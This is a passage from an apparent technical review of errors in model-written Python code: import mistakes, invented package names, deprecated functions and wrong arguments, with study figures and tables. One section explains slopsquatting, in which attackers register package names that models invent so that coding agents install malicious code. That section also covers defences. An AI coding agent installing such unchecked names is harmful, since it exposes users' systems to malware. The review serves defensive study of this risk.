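Majdoub and colleagues then built a system that looks up documentation before it writes code. A language model lists the libraries the task needs. A search tool finds their official documentation and extracts import lines and short examples. The model uses these to write the program. The system then compiles the program, installs missing packages, and has a model compare the imports and calls with the documentation. It sends any program with errors back for correction, up to a fixed number of rounds.

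The researchers tested the system on 300 new tasks for five frameworks, using GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Mistral and Llama 3. The table shows the total errors across all five models.

| Error | Task description only | With the system | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong import path | 322 | 182 | 43% |
| Missing import | 187 | 132 | 29% |
| Invented import | 164 | 76 | 54% |
| Deprecated import | 373 | 192 | 49% |
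| Unused import | 171 | 71 | 58% |
| All errors | 1,217 | 653 | 46% |

The system's error reductions ranged from 38% for GPT-5 (from 168 to 104) to 55% for Mistral (from 302 to 137). Overall, more than half of the errors remained. GPT-5's wrong import paths fell only from 35 to 31.

The documentation mattered more than the other parts of the system. DeepSeek-V3 made 196 errors without the system and 114 with it. Removing only the documentation search raised the number to 177, removing only the final check against the documentation raised it to 149, and removing only the compile step raised it to 132.

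Majdoub and colleagues also report a "correctness rate", which rose from 81% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 77% for Llama 3. This rate counts files that compile, but compiling checks only syntax, so a file with a wrong path or a missing import can count as correct. The error counts are better evidence of what the system achieved.

The paper's two samples gave surprisingly different results. The first contained 2.3 errors per file. In the second, Mistral made about 1.0 error per file and DeepSeek-V3 about 0.7, although models from both families had written code for the first sample. Deprecated imports made up only 7% of errors in the first sample but were the most common error for four of the five models in the second. Differences in the tasks, model versions or labelling could each explain the gap. Neither sample gives a reliable error rate for other projects.

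### Omission and outdated knowledge

A missing import is usually an oversight. In the `hashlib` example, the model called the right function correctly, and adding one line made the program work. A wrong import path usually comes from a gap in the model's knowledge. GPT-5.2 chose suitable LangChain classes but imported three of them from modules that no longer contain them in the current version. Anyone can find a missing import by reading the file, but finding a wrong path requires information about the library.

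This difference also appears when models review code. *DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso et al., 2026) paired 1,951 pieces of code in seven languages, 374 of them in Python, with versions that each contained one error, and showed both versions to eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A model scored a point only if it accepted the correct version and rejected the faulty one. All eight did best on undefined names. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, scored 98.1% on undefined names and 83.4% on imports that do not exist. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 96.2% and 75.4%.

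Imports were also the hardest for models to write. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, correctly filled in missing code in 77.1% of the cases testing imports and in 85% to 91% of the cases testing undefined names, methods or parameters. Erfanian and colleagues had selected examples that fooled other models, so these scores do not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary code. The undefined names included ordinary variables as well as names that need an import.

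The documentation system's results only partly fit the distinction. For all five models, missing imports fell by a smaller percentage than invented and deprecated imports, as expected if documentation mainly supplies knowledge the model lacks. Wrong paths fit less well because they fell by a smaller percentage than missing imports for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, although they fell by more than half for Mistral and Llama 3.

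Some missing imports may also reflect a gap in knowledge. Majdoub and colleagues note that some of the missing imports in their sample involved core parts of LangChain, AutoGen or CrewAI, and suggest that models have trouble keeping track of what these changing frameworks require. If a model uses `ChatOpenAI` without importing it, asking it to add the import may produce the outdated path `langchain.chat_models`. Asking the model directly for the import line would distinguish a gap in knowledge from an oversight, but the study did not test this.

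## Imports of packages that do not exist

Besides using wrong import paths for real libraries, models import libraries that nobody has published, an error researchers call package hallucination. The error looks harmless at first because Python raises a `ModuleNotFoundError` and the program stops.

Installing the missing package, the usual fix, can be dangerous. If no package on PyPI has that name, `pip install` reports an error and installs nothing. But anyone with an email address can publish a package under an unclaimed name. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), neither PyPI nor npm, the JavaScript registry, reviews first uploads. If an attacker has published malicious code under the invented name, pip downloads it and may run it during installation. A coding agent can run `pip install` without any person reading the name.

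This attack is called slopsquatting. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. It is a variant of typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of popular packages and wait for people to mistype the names.

Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, tested whether anyone would install a package whose name a model had invented. He asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noted the names they made up more than once. He then published a harmless package under one of those names, `huggingface-cli`. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Download counts include automated copies and scanners, so fewer than 30,000 people were misled.

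### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, measured how often models invent packages. Sixteen models produced 576,000 code samples for programming tasks in Python and JavaScript. Half of the tasks came from Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

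Import lines do not reliably identify packages, so the researchers collected package names in three other ways. They read the install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages would help with the original task. Then they compared every name with lists of all PyPI and npm packages from January 2024.

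Of 2.23 million package names generated by the models, 19.7% were on neither list of existing packages, including 205,474 different invented names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. The rate was 15.8% for Python and 21.3% for JavaScript. Most of the names came from direct questions about packages, so these figures do not measure the share of programs with an invented import.

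Models often invent the same package name again when a prompt is repeated. Researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never appeared again in 39%. Names that recur reliably are more useful to attackers, because they can find them by asking the same model similar questions.

Few of the invented Python names were misspellings of real ones. Only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package name, and almost half differed from the nearest one by six or more. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages. Just 0.17% were packages that had been deleted from PyPI, although Spracklen and colleagues had expected many. All 16 models did, however, invent more names for prompts about questions and packages popular in the previous year.

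### Five models from 2026

In April 2026, Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The table shows the share of package names that did not exist and the share of answers that contained at least one such name. The last column is calculated from Churilov's figures and leaves out prompts that the model declined or answered without usable code.

| Model | Invented, of all names | Invented, of Python names | All answers with an invented name | Prompts without usable code | Answers with code that had an invented name |
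|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per name and the lowest per answer. It gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and these empty answers lower the rate per answer but not the rate per name, because they contain no package names. Among answers with code, GPT-5.4-mini's rate per answer falls in the middle. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, which may have affected both rates.

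The measured rate of invented packages also depends on how answers of different lengths are counted. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that a small Qwen model invented 35.1% of all the Python packages it recommended, but only 21.1% when the rate was calculated for each prompt and then averaged. The pooled rate is higher because the model's longest lists contained the most inventions and count for more in it. The averaged rate is closer to the risk of a single request, while the pooled rate is better for comparing how reliably models name packages.

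DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as the closed models. In 2024, the open models were four times worse than the commercial ones. But the gap has closed only for strong open models. Djire and colleagues tested eight open models small enough to run on one graphics card, and between 12% and 36% of the Python packages these models recommended did not exist.

The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements in the code, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models for package names. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates look better. The results do not cover models released after March 2026.

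All five models invented 104 of the same package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. In 2024, by contrast, 81% of distinct invented names came from only one model. Churilov suggests that the models learned the shared names from the same public text, such as tutorials that refer to a package by its module name. A malicious package registered under one of these names could reach users of several AI companies. Registries can also act on a short list of shared names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules already blocked many names on an earlier list but left 41 open to registration.

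### Correct imports counted as inventions

The first three versions of Churilov's paper reported higher rates, from 4.6% to 6.1%, and 127 names shared by all models. These figures were too high partly because the module name in a correct import can differ from the package name. For example, a script that searches PyPI for `cv2`, the module in the image-processing package `opencv-python`, finds nothing and wrongly counts the import as invented.

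| Line in an answer | Package of that name on PyPI | Correct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| `import cv2` | none | correct, the module comes from `opencv-python` |
| `pip install cv2` | none | invented package name |
| `import json` | none | correct, part of the standard library |
| `from PIL import Image` | yes, but a different package | correct, the module comes from `Pillow` |

The same name can therefore be right in an import and wrong in an install command. Version 4 of the paper, from November 2026, uses a table that maps common import names to packages. The paper drops a name if it appeared only in imports and the table maps it to a real package. It keeps any name that a model also told the user to install, because pip would fetch whatever package has that exact name.

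Outdated lists also caused errors. The earlier versions used package lists from 2025, so packages published after the lists but before the experiment were counted as invented. For version 4, Churilov checked each name on the live registries with two methods, in two rounds at least twelve hours apart. He counted a name as invented only if no package with that name existed when the model wrote it.

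The corrections reduced the number of invented mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions that Churilov removed, 189 were correct import names, 51 belonged to packages that had already existed, 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, and 12 were unclear cases or spelling variants. The rates of all five models fell by about a fifth. The shared list shrank to 104 names, and 26 of the names that dropped out had come only from correct import statements.

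Standard-library modules can distort the count even more, since `os`, `math` and `json` are not on any registry. Djire and colleagues found that counting these modules as invented packages raised their Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. Under ordinary sampling, the average rate for the eight small models was 32.3% when the modules were counted as invented and 24.7% when they were not.

Mismatches between import names and package names may still affect one of Churilov's main results. All five models did worse in Python than in JavaScript, by 2.3 to 3.5 points per name, the reverse of the 2024 finding. Churilov suggests that Python's mixed naming styles give models more ways to build a plausible wrong name. But the study's table of import names covers only about 1,157 common cases, and it still counts rarer mismatches as invented packages. JavaScript imports normally use the published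 package name, so this miscounting would mainly raise the Python rate.

### How often someone registers an invented name

An accident let Churilov test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. On 29 April 2026 he sent the list of shared names in confidence to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a software security company. The next day the list went by mistake into the paper's public repository, where it stayed until November. Churilov set the analysis plan before checking which names people had registered.

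Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, made up of 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% of each group. The main comparison was between published names and names that exactly four of the models had invented, matched by length and frequency. In that comparison, people had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 others.

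The experiment found no effect of publication on registrations, but it was too small to detect a modest one. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.5, and a rise of 2.5 points from the normal rate of 1% would more than triple registrations. With groups of this size, the test could reliably detect only an increase to about 10%.

Researchers and defenders also reserve package names, so a registration is not necessarily an attack. Churilov did not open 22 of the 25 packages. Of the other three, one npm package had a record in a malware database and two were empty.

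The models also suggested at least 23 package names, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, that had hosted malware before the experiment. The registries had since removed the malware. Some of these packages may have been ordinary typosquatting, and the models may have learned the names from public text, so this does not prove that attackers chose those names because models invent them. Either way, a model can keep recommending a name long after the registry has removed the malware.

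### Checking names against a registry

The simplest defence is to look up each package name on PyPI before installing it. If a name does not exist, pip will refuse to install it anyway, but the lookup warns the developer before the name goes into a project's list of requirements, where it could become dangerous if someone registers it later. The lookup offers no protection once an attacker has published a package under the invented name, because the package then exists and passes the check.

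Spracklen and colleagues rejected filtering against the full registry list for this reason. They considered a list of known good packages, such as the most popular ones, more effective, but said that it has to be kept up to date and excludes new and rarely used libraries.

The detector in *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tries to judge packages that do exist. If a name is on PyPI, the detector passes it to a small classifier trained to separate suspicious packages from established ones. The classifier relies mostly on how many maintainers the package lists and whether it links to GitHub. In tests with Llama models, the detector flagged 179 names, about half of which were on PyPI.

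Raj and Sahu overstate their result when they conclude that a lookup alone would have missed half of the invented packages. Of the 90 flags on existing packages, 54 are for `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are import names of well-known libraries. The detector checks its table of import names only when PyPI has no package of that name, so it can flag a correct `from PIL import Image`. An attacker can also weaken one of the detector's two main signals by adding a GitHub link to a package's description.

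Other methods try to stop models from inventing package names. Spracklen and colleagues searched a database of popular packages and added the five closest matches to the prompt. This lowered the rate of invented names from 26.3% to 13.4% for CodeLlama 7B, but only from 16.1% to 12.2% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B. In tests by Djire and colleagues, a similar method lowered the Python rate of all eight models but raised the JavaScript rate of seven. Fine-tuning (further training) reduced DeepSeek Coder's rate to 2.7%, but it also lowered the model's score on the HumanEval coding benchmark from 51.4% to 25.3%.

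### Blocking invalid names during generation

A model that picks one token at a time can be prevented from finishing an invalid name. PackMonitor, a tool by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, does this as follows:

1. Before use, it turns a list of 706,618 PyPI package names into an automaton, a structure that records which characters can follow each possible beginning of a name.
2. While the model writes, a parser watches for `pip install` inside a code block. Outside such commands, PackMonitor changes nothing.
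3. When the model starts a package name, PackMonitor finds all tokens that could still lead to a name on the list and sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. The model can end the name only when the characters so far form a complete entry.

If the list contained only `pandas`, `pandera` and `polars`, a model that had written `pand` could continue with `as` or `era`, but not with `ora`.

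PackMonitor reduced the share of recommended packages that did not exist from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero in all five open models tested. Generation took 7% to 28% longer. Building the automaton takes more than four seconds, but PackMonitor builds it only once and then loads it in under a tenth of a second. HumanEval scores did not change, but this is weak evidence that the tool is harmless, because those short exercises rarely call for an install command.

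PackMonitor prevents invented package names by stopping the model from writing any name that is missing from its list. When PackMonitor blocks an invented name, the model has to complete some other name that exists, and that package may have nothing to do with the task. Liu and colleagues checked that the models still recommended about as many packages as before, but not whether the packages suited the tasks.

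PackMonitor also does not act on import statements, requirements files or the configuration files that automated systems use to install software. It needs control over how the model selects tokens, which users of closed models generally do not have.

PackMonitor's protection against malicious packages depends entirely on its list of allowed packages. Liu and colleagues recommend refreshing the list regularly to include new packages. But a refresh from PyPI also adds any invented name that an attacker has registered since the last one, and PackMonitor then lets the model write it. A company can avoid this by using its own list of approved packages, but it must then review each new library before its developers can use it.

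## Deprecated and removed library functions

A removed function, unlike an invented package, once worked, as `df.append(row)` did before pandas 2.0. Whether an old call still works depends on the installed version and on how the maintainers retired the function.

### How libraries retire functions

Peterson's *PEP 387* (2009) sets the policy for Python itself and its standard library:

1. The maintainers add a warning that appears whenever a program uses the old function. The message should name the release in which the function will stop working.
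2. They keep the function working for at least two years. Since January 2025, the policy has recommended five.
3. They remove the function together with the warning.

An old function that needs little upkeep, for instance because it only passes its arguments to the new one, can stay indefinitely. The policy also allows "soft deprecation", in which the documentation advises against using the function in new code, but Python prints no warning and the maintainers plan no removal.

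Maintainers of other libraries set their own timetables for removing functions. The pandas maintainers removed `append` less than 15 months after deprecating it. To find out what is typical, He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, searched the changelogs of 33 libraries and collected 830 cases in which the maintainers named both an old API and its replacement. For each pair, they wrote a working call to the old API and ran it unchanged on successive releases up to August 2025. They recorded when the call first failed and when the old definition disappeared from the source code.

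In 68.6% of the pairs, the old call still worked in the release that announced the deprecation. In the other 31%, it had already failed by then, so users got no warning period. The true share with no warning period may be lower, because He and Xiao dated each deprecation by the first changelog entry that named both the old API and its replacement, and did not count earlier notices that named no replacement.

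The old definition was still in the source code at that point in only 56.4% of the pairs. Maintainers often delete a function but keep its name working. In version 6.3.0 of Tornado, a web library, the line `get_secure_cookie = get_signed_cookie` makes the old name point to the new function. Conversely, JAX, a library for numerical computing, disabled `jax.tree_flatten` in version 0.6.0 but kept the function's definition internally. A tool that looks for removed functions therefore has to run the calls, because the presence or absence of a definition in the source code doesn't reliably show whether a call works.

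Replacing an old call can require changing its arguments as well as its name. Among the 731 pairs whose parameters He and Xiao could match, about a third had different parameters. Parameters changed most often for functions (41.0%), followed by classes (32.2%) and methods (28.8%). The most common single change was an added positional parameter, which breaks an old call only if the parameter has no default. A programmer therefore has to check the arguments in all of these cases, but not all of the old calls will fail.

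### Crashes, warnings and silent changes

An outdated call can have very different results:

| Old function in the installed version | Example | Result of the call |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecated but still present | `df.append(row)` in pandas 1.4 | Runs, with a warning |
| Old name points to the new function | `get_secure_cookie` in Tornado 6.3 | Runs, and the alias itself adds no warning |
| Public name removed | `jax.tree_flatten` in JAX 0.6 | `AttributeError` |
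| Name kept, but the function only raises an error | 9 of He and Xiao's pairs | An exception chosen by the maintainers |
| Name kept, parameters changed | An argument the new version no longer accepts | `TypeError`, or a silent change if the old arguments still fit |
| Name kept, result changed | `value_counts` in pandas 2.0 | Runs, with a different result |

Crashes are easier to notice than warnings because Python hides many warnings by default. *PEP 565* acknowledges that hiding them made them much less effective as advance notice of breaking changes.

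A deprecated function that still runs can also give a worse answer than its replacement. In *Torch.lstsq returns wrong results*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, Kiran asked why `torch.lstsq` gave wrong numbers for a small least-squares problem that SciPy solved correctly. The matrix had two identical rows, so it was not full rank, and the documentation of `torch.lstsq` covers only full-rank matrices. The reply recommended `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

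### How often models write outdated calls

Wang and colleagues made the first large measurement of deprecated functions in model-written code. They collected 145 pairs of a deprecated function and its replacement from the documentation and changelogs of eight libraries. They then searched public repositories and found 9,022 functions that called a deprecated function ("outdated") and 19,103 that called a replacement ("up-to-date").

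Seven models received each of these functions, cut off just before the line with the call, and had to write the next line. Three were CodeGen models from 2022, and the other four, DeepSeek-Coder, StarCoder2, CodeLlama and GPT-3.5, date from 2023 and early 2024. All are far weaker than the models of late 2026. The models were not told the library version and always picked the most likely next token.

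A script sorted each completion by the function it called: the deprecated one, the replacement or something else. Let *D* be the number of completions with the deprecated function, *R* the number with the replacement, and *N* the number of prompts. The two measures are:

- API usage plausibility = (*D* + *R*) / *N*
- deprecated usage rate = *D* / (*D* + *R*)

Suppose a model completes 200 prompts and writes the deprecated function 10 times, the replacement 30 times and something else 160 times. Its API usage plausibility is 40/200, or 20%. Its deprecated usage rate is 10/40, or 25%, although only 5% of all its completions contain the deprecated function.

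The other 160 completions may still be correct. In an example from *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a model had to check whether an object was close to its goal. One of five completions used the deprecated `torch.norm` and one used its replacement, `torch.linalg.norm`. The other three compared the positions with functions such as `torch.isclose`, which is also plausible.

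| Model | API usage plausibility, all prompts | Deprecated usage rate, outdated code | Deprecated usage rate, up-to-date code | Deprecated usage rate, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 11.0% | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| CodeGen 2B | 18.8% | 89.6% | 11.3% | 32.6% |
| CodeGen 6B | 22.7% | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 11.0% | 69.7% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 9.3% | 79.4% | 17.0% | 34.4% |
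| CodeLlama 7B | 23.4% | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.2% | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% |

Overall, 25% to 37% of the completions that used either the deprecated function or its replacement used the deprecated one. The surrounding code affected this rate much more than the choice of model did. The rate was 70% to 90% when the surrounding code came from an outdated function and 9% to 18% when it came from an up-to-date one.

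The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of prompts, about a third of which came from outdated code. If half had, GPT-3.5's rate would have been about 49% instead of 37.4%. A developer starting a new project should expect a rate closer to the up-to-date column, and one extending an old program should expect a rate closer to the outdated column.

*Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) wrongly states that 37.4% of GPT-3.5's API predictions are deprecated. That figure applies only to the 13.2% of completions that used one of the two functions, so about 5% of all completions contained the deprecated function.

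Wang and colleagues compared function names and did not run the code, so their results do not show how many of the outdated calls would crash, print a warning or work normally. In a project that uses an old library version, the deprecated function may be the only one available. For example, PyTorch releases from before `torch.lstsq` was deprecated do not include `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

### Old code in the training data

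Wang and colleagues attribute the outdated calls partly to old calls in the training code. In their sample, the new functions were about twice as common as the old ones, which does not fit the usual argument that old code outnumbers new code, though that argument may still hold for individual libraries. The table compares the share of outdated functions in each library's sample with the range of deprecated usage rates across the seven models.

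| Library | Pairs | Outdated share of the sample | Similarity of old and new contexts | Deprecated usage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 4 | 14% | 0.094 | 30–50% |
| NumPy | 3 | 16% | 0.056 | below 20% |
| TensorFlow | 57 | 24% | 0.078 | below 25% |
| seaborn | 3 | 40% | 0.054 | 20–60% |
| PyTorch | 21 | 42% | 0.126 | 50–70% |
| scikit-learn | 18 | 45% | 0.060 | below 20% |
| pandas | 10 | 50% | 0.193 | 30–80% |
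| Transformers | 29 | 61% | 0.672 | 40–100% |

The share of outdated code for a library is consistent with how often models write outdated code for six libraries, but not for scikit-learn or SciPy. Models rarely write outdated scikit-learn code even though it is common, and they often write outdated SciPy code even though it is rare. The comparison is also partly circular because the functions used to calculate the share also served as prompts. Libraries with more outdated functions therefore had more outdated prompts, which raise the rate by themselves.

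The similarity between outdated and up-to-date code explains the rates slightly better. For each library, Wang and colleagues collected the variable and function names in both kinds of code and divided the number of shared names by the total number of distinct names, which gives a score from 0 (no shared names) to 1 (identical sets). The more similar the two kinds of code are, the less indication the context gives a model of which function to use. The rates fit this pattern for every library except seaborn, which had the lowest similarity but a rate of up to 60%. The evidence for both patterns is weak because there are only eight libraries, and three of them have only three or four pairs.

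Old code does outnumber new code when a replacement is very recent. In a test for Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026), a coding agent had to set up a project for SharePoint, Microsoft's platform for company websites. It used the old generator, which has years of tutorials behind it, even when the prompt asked for the new command-line tool. Microsoft attributes this to the amount of old text in the training data. The post gives no counts and concerns a command-line tool, not a Python library, but it shows that more capable agents can still have the problem.

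### Missing deprecation notices

Models also lack information about deprecations when they write a call, because maintainers publish the notices in documentation, changelogs and the library's source code, while the calls appear in millions of other files that do not mention the deprecations. The notices are hard to recognise. In a sample of 165 changelogs, He and Xiao found a dedicated section for deprecations in only 38. Elsewhere, they had to search for words such as "moved", "instead" and "renamed".

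The results by model are consistent with this explanation. The three CodeGen models had the same design and training data, but the largest had a higher deprecated usage rate (34.2%) than the smallest (24.9%). Greater size helped the models predict either the deprecated function or its replacement more often, but did not help them avoid the deprecated one.

A later knowledge cutoff does not by itself stop models from writing deprecated functions. Lin and colleagues tested the same 145 pairs on newer small models, including Qwen2.5-Coder, with training data up to February 2024, and Google's CodeGemma. They used only code that originally called the replacement, and kept the contexts in which a model wrote the deprecated function in all three attempts. Qwen2.5-Coder did so in 1,401 contexts, covering 75 deprecated functions, and CodeGemma in 905 contexts, covering 71. All of these functions had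 been deprecated before the models' knowledge cutoffs. However, Liu and colleagues found that functions deprecated after the cutoff are harder to remove from a model by further training.

### Outdated surrounding code

The strongest evidence is for the effect of the prompt. As with undefined names, models tend to imitate the code they are given, so a function full of old calls makes another old call more likely. Wang and colleagues calculated the probability that each of the six open models gave to the names of the deprecated function and its replacement after every prompt. The deprecated name was more likely after outdated code, and the replacement after up-to-date code. For both kinds of prompt, 70% to 90% of the completions that used either function matched the original author's choice.

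The study did not separate two possible explanations for this effect. A model may infer the age of the code from its variables and neighbouring calls, or it may have seen the same public file in training and memorised the next line. A test on private or newly written code would rule out memorisation. Wang and colleagues also compared different functions by different programmers, and a more direct test would change only the age of the neighbouring calls within one function.

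The prompt cannot be the only cause, because models still wrote deprecated functions in 9% to 18% of the relevant completions when the surrounding code was up to date.

*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) reports tests of Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that could be solved with either a current function or a deprecated one that still worked. The researchers scored each answer twice, first accepting either function and then only the current one.

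| Task | Passed, either function accepted | Passed, only current functions accepted | Share of passing answers with a deprecated function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing new code | 30.5% | 22.0% | 28% |
| Updating existing code | 64.6% | 42.7% | 34% |

The gap between the two scores is 8.5 points for new code and 22 points for existing code, but much of the difference arises because the model solved about twice as many of the updating tasks. Deprecated functions appeared in 28% of the passing answers for new code and 34% of those for existing code. The percentages are consistent with a set of 82 tasks, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Unlike the prompts of Wang and colleagues, these stated the library versions, which may have weakened the influence of the old code in the prompt.

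### Swapping the function or adding a note

Wang and colleagues tried two simple repairs. Both need a list of deprecated functions and their replacements, and both start when a script finds a listed deprecated function in a completed line. They compiled the list for the eight libraries in about three working days.

The first repair, ReplaceAPI, swaps the function while the model is writing:

1. It deletes the deprecated function's name and everything after it.
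2. It inserts the name of the replacement.
3. The model continues from there and writes the arguments again.

The second, InsertPrompt, adds a comment to the code with the original line, a notice that the function is deprecated and the name of the replacement. The model then writes the whole line again, with no change to how it generates code.

The researchers tested both repairs on cases where the original code was up to date but a model had written the deprecated function, roughly 200 to 560 cases per model. They measured how often the new line used the replacement function and how often it matched the original programmer's line exactly, ignoring the names of returned values.

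| Model | Swap: replacement used | Swap: exact match | Note: replacement used | Note: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 92.1% | 30.8% | 25.7% | 8.9% |
| CodeGen 2B | 88.2% | 38.8% | 66.1% | 23.3% |
| CodeGen 6B | 85.2% | 43.5% | 77.4% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 99.6% | 31.7% | 93.5% | 24.4% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 90.9% | 42.2% | 85.3% | 29.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 99.5% | 48.1% | 95.5% | 43.3% |
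| GPT-3.5 | not possible | not possible | 97.2% | 20.5% |

Swapping worked better than the note for all six open models, but it requires token-by-token control over the model's output, which GPT-3.5's users do not have. The note worked well with models that follow instructions. This supports the idea that missing information is one cause of outdated calls, though the note also told the model which function to use.

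Neither repair was tested on outdated code, where deprecated calls are most common, because outdated functions contain no up-to-date line to compare the repaired code with. In such code, the surrounding lines might make the model more likely to keep the deprecated call.

### Why a swapped name is not enough

Some swaps failed because the model kept extending the new name. In one case, ReplaceAPI changed `tf.saved_model.loader.load` to `tf.saved_model.load`, and CodeGen 2B continued with `_meta_graph_def(...)`, producing a call to the incorrect function `tf.saved_model.load_meta_graph_def`.

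More often, the function was right but the rest of the line was not. Wang and colleagues use `torch.lstsq` and `torch.linalg.lstsq` as an example of a replacement with the same parameters and usage. The deprecation notice on PyTorch's *torch.lstsq* page contradicts this. The new function takes its two arguments in the opposite order and returns different values. In the following lines, `A` is the matrix of the least-squares problem and `B` holds the values to fit:

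```python
X, _ = torch.lstsq(B, A)               # old function, two results
X, _ = torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)        # name swapped: ValueError
X = torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A).solution  # runs, but solves the wrong problem
X = torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution  # correct
```

The second line fails because the new function returns four values and the line unpacks only two. ReplaceAPI cannot prevent this error, since it keeps everything to the left of the function name. The third line is worse because PyTorch raises no exception. In the documentation's example, `A` has five rows and three columns and `B` has five rows and two columns, and both argument orders are valid because the matrices have the same number of rows. The correct solution has three rows and two columns, while the reversed call returns two rows and three columns. If `A` and `B` had the same shape, the reversed call would even return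 a result of the correct shape.

In this case, a swap can turn a call that crashes on a current version of PyTorch into one that returns wrong numbers. The model may still write the arguments in the correct order, because ReplaceAPI lets it regenerate them. But the new name alone does not indicate that the order has changed, and a model trained mostly on old code may repeat the old order.

Some deprecated functions have more than one replacement. Wang and colleagues pair the deprecated function with each replacement separately, and their procedure stops at the first pair that matches. It therefore always inserts the first replacement listed, whether or not it suits the program.

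Lin and colleagues tested ReplaceAPI again on Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeGemma and DeepSeek-Coder. The new line contained the right function in about 98% of cases for all three models, but matched the original line exactly in only 22.8%, 21.7% and 13.3%. Exact match is a strict test because a line with a different variable name can be just as correct. According to Lin and colleagues, models of this size rarely exceed 30% on it even in ordinary code completion. The right function name does not guarantee the right line, but we can't tell from these figures how many of the lines that didn't match were wrong. That would require running the code, which neither group did.

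## Wrong functions and wrong arguments

A function call can be wrong even when the library is current. When a program has to sort a pandas table by price, highest first, a model can choose a real function that does something else, invent a function, invent or leave out a parameter (a name in the function's signature), or pass an unsuitable argument (the value given for a parameter).

| Fault | Code | Result |
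|---|---|---|
| None | `df.sort_values("price", ascending=False)` | Highest price first |
| Real function, wrong job | `df.sort_index(ascending=False)` | Runs, but sorts by row label |
| Invented function | `df.sort_by("price")` | `AttributeError` |
| Invented parameter | `df.sort_values("price", descending=True)` | `TypeError` |
| Missing parameter | `df.sort_values(ascending=False)` | `TypeError` |
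| Valid parameter, wrong value | `df.sort_values("price", ascending=True)` | Runs, but puts the lowest price first |

Two of the five wrong calls run without an error. The parameter `descending` exists in Polars, another Python library for tables, so a model could write it by mixing up the two libraries.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, separate inventions from ordinary errors by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without replacing what it relies on. Under this test, `sort_by` is an invention, `ascending=True` is an ordinary error, and calling `sort_index` is a borderline case. Dasu and colleagues treat a real but unsuitable function as an error if it could meet the requirement under some reading, and as an invention if the model's output describes it as doing something it does not do. Miranda-Pena and colleagues define hallucinations more broadly,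 including arguments of the wrong data type.

### How Python matches arguments to parameters

Python's *Calls*, a chapter of the language reference, describes how the interpreter binds arguments to parameters:

1. Python creates an empty slot for each parameter.
2. Positional arguments, which the caller passes without a name, fill the first slots in order. If there are too many, Python raises a `TypeError`, unless the signature contains a parameter such as `*args` that collects the surplus.
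3. Each keyword argument, such as `ascending=False`, fills the slot with the same name. If that slot is already full, Python raises a `TypeError`. It also does so if no parameter has that name, unless the signature contains a parameter such as `**kwargs` that collects unknown keywords.
4. Default values fill the remaining slots. If a slot has no default, Python raises a `TypeError`.

These steps check only the number and names of the arguments. Python does not check whether a value has the right type or meaning, so any such check must be in the function's own code.

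The standard library's `re.sub(pattern, repl, string, count=0, flags=0)` replaces text. Its `count` parameter limits the number of replacements, and `flags` changes how the search works:

```python
re.sub("cat", "dog")                                  # TypeError: string is missing
re.sub("cat", "dog", "Cat cat", ignorecase=True)      # TypeError: no such parameter
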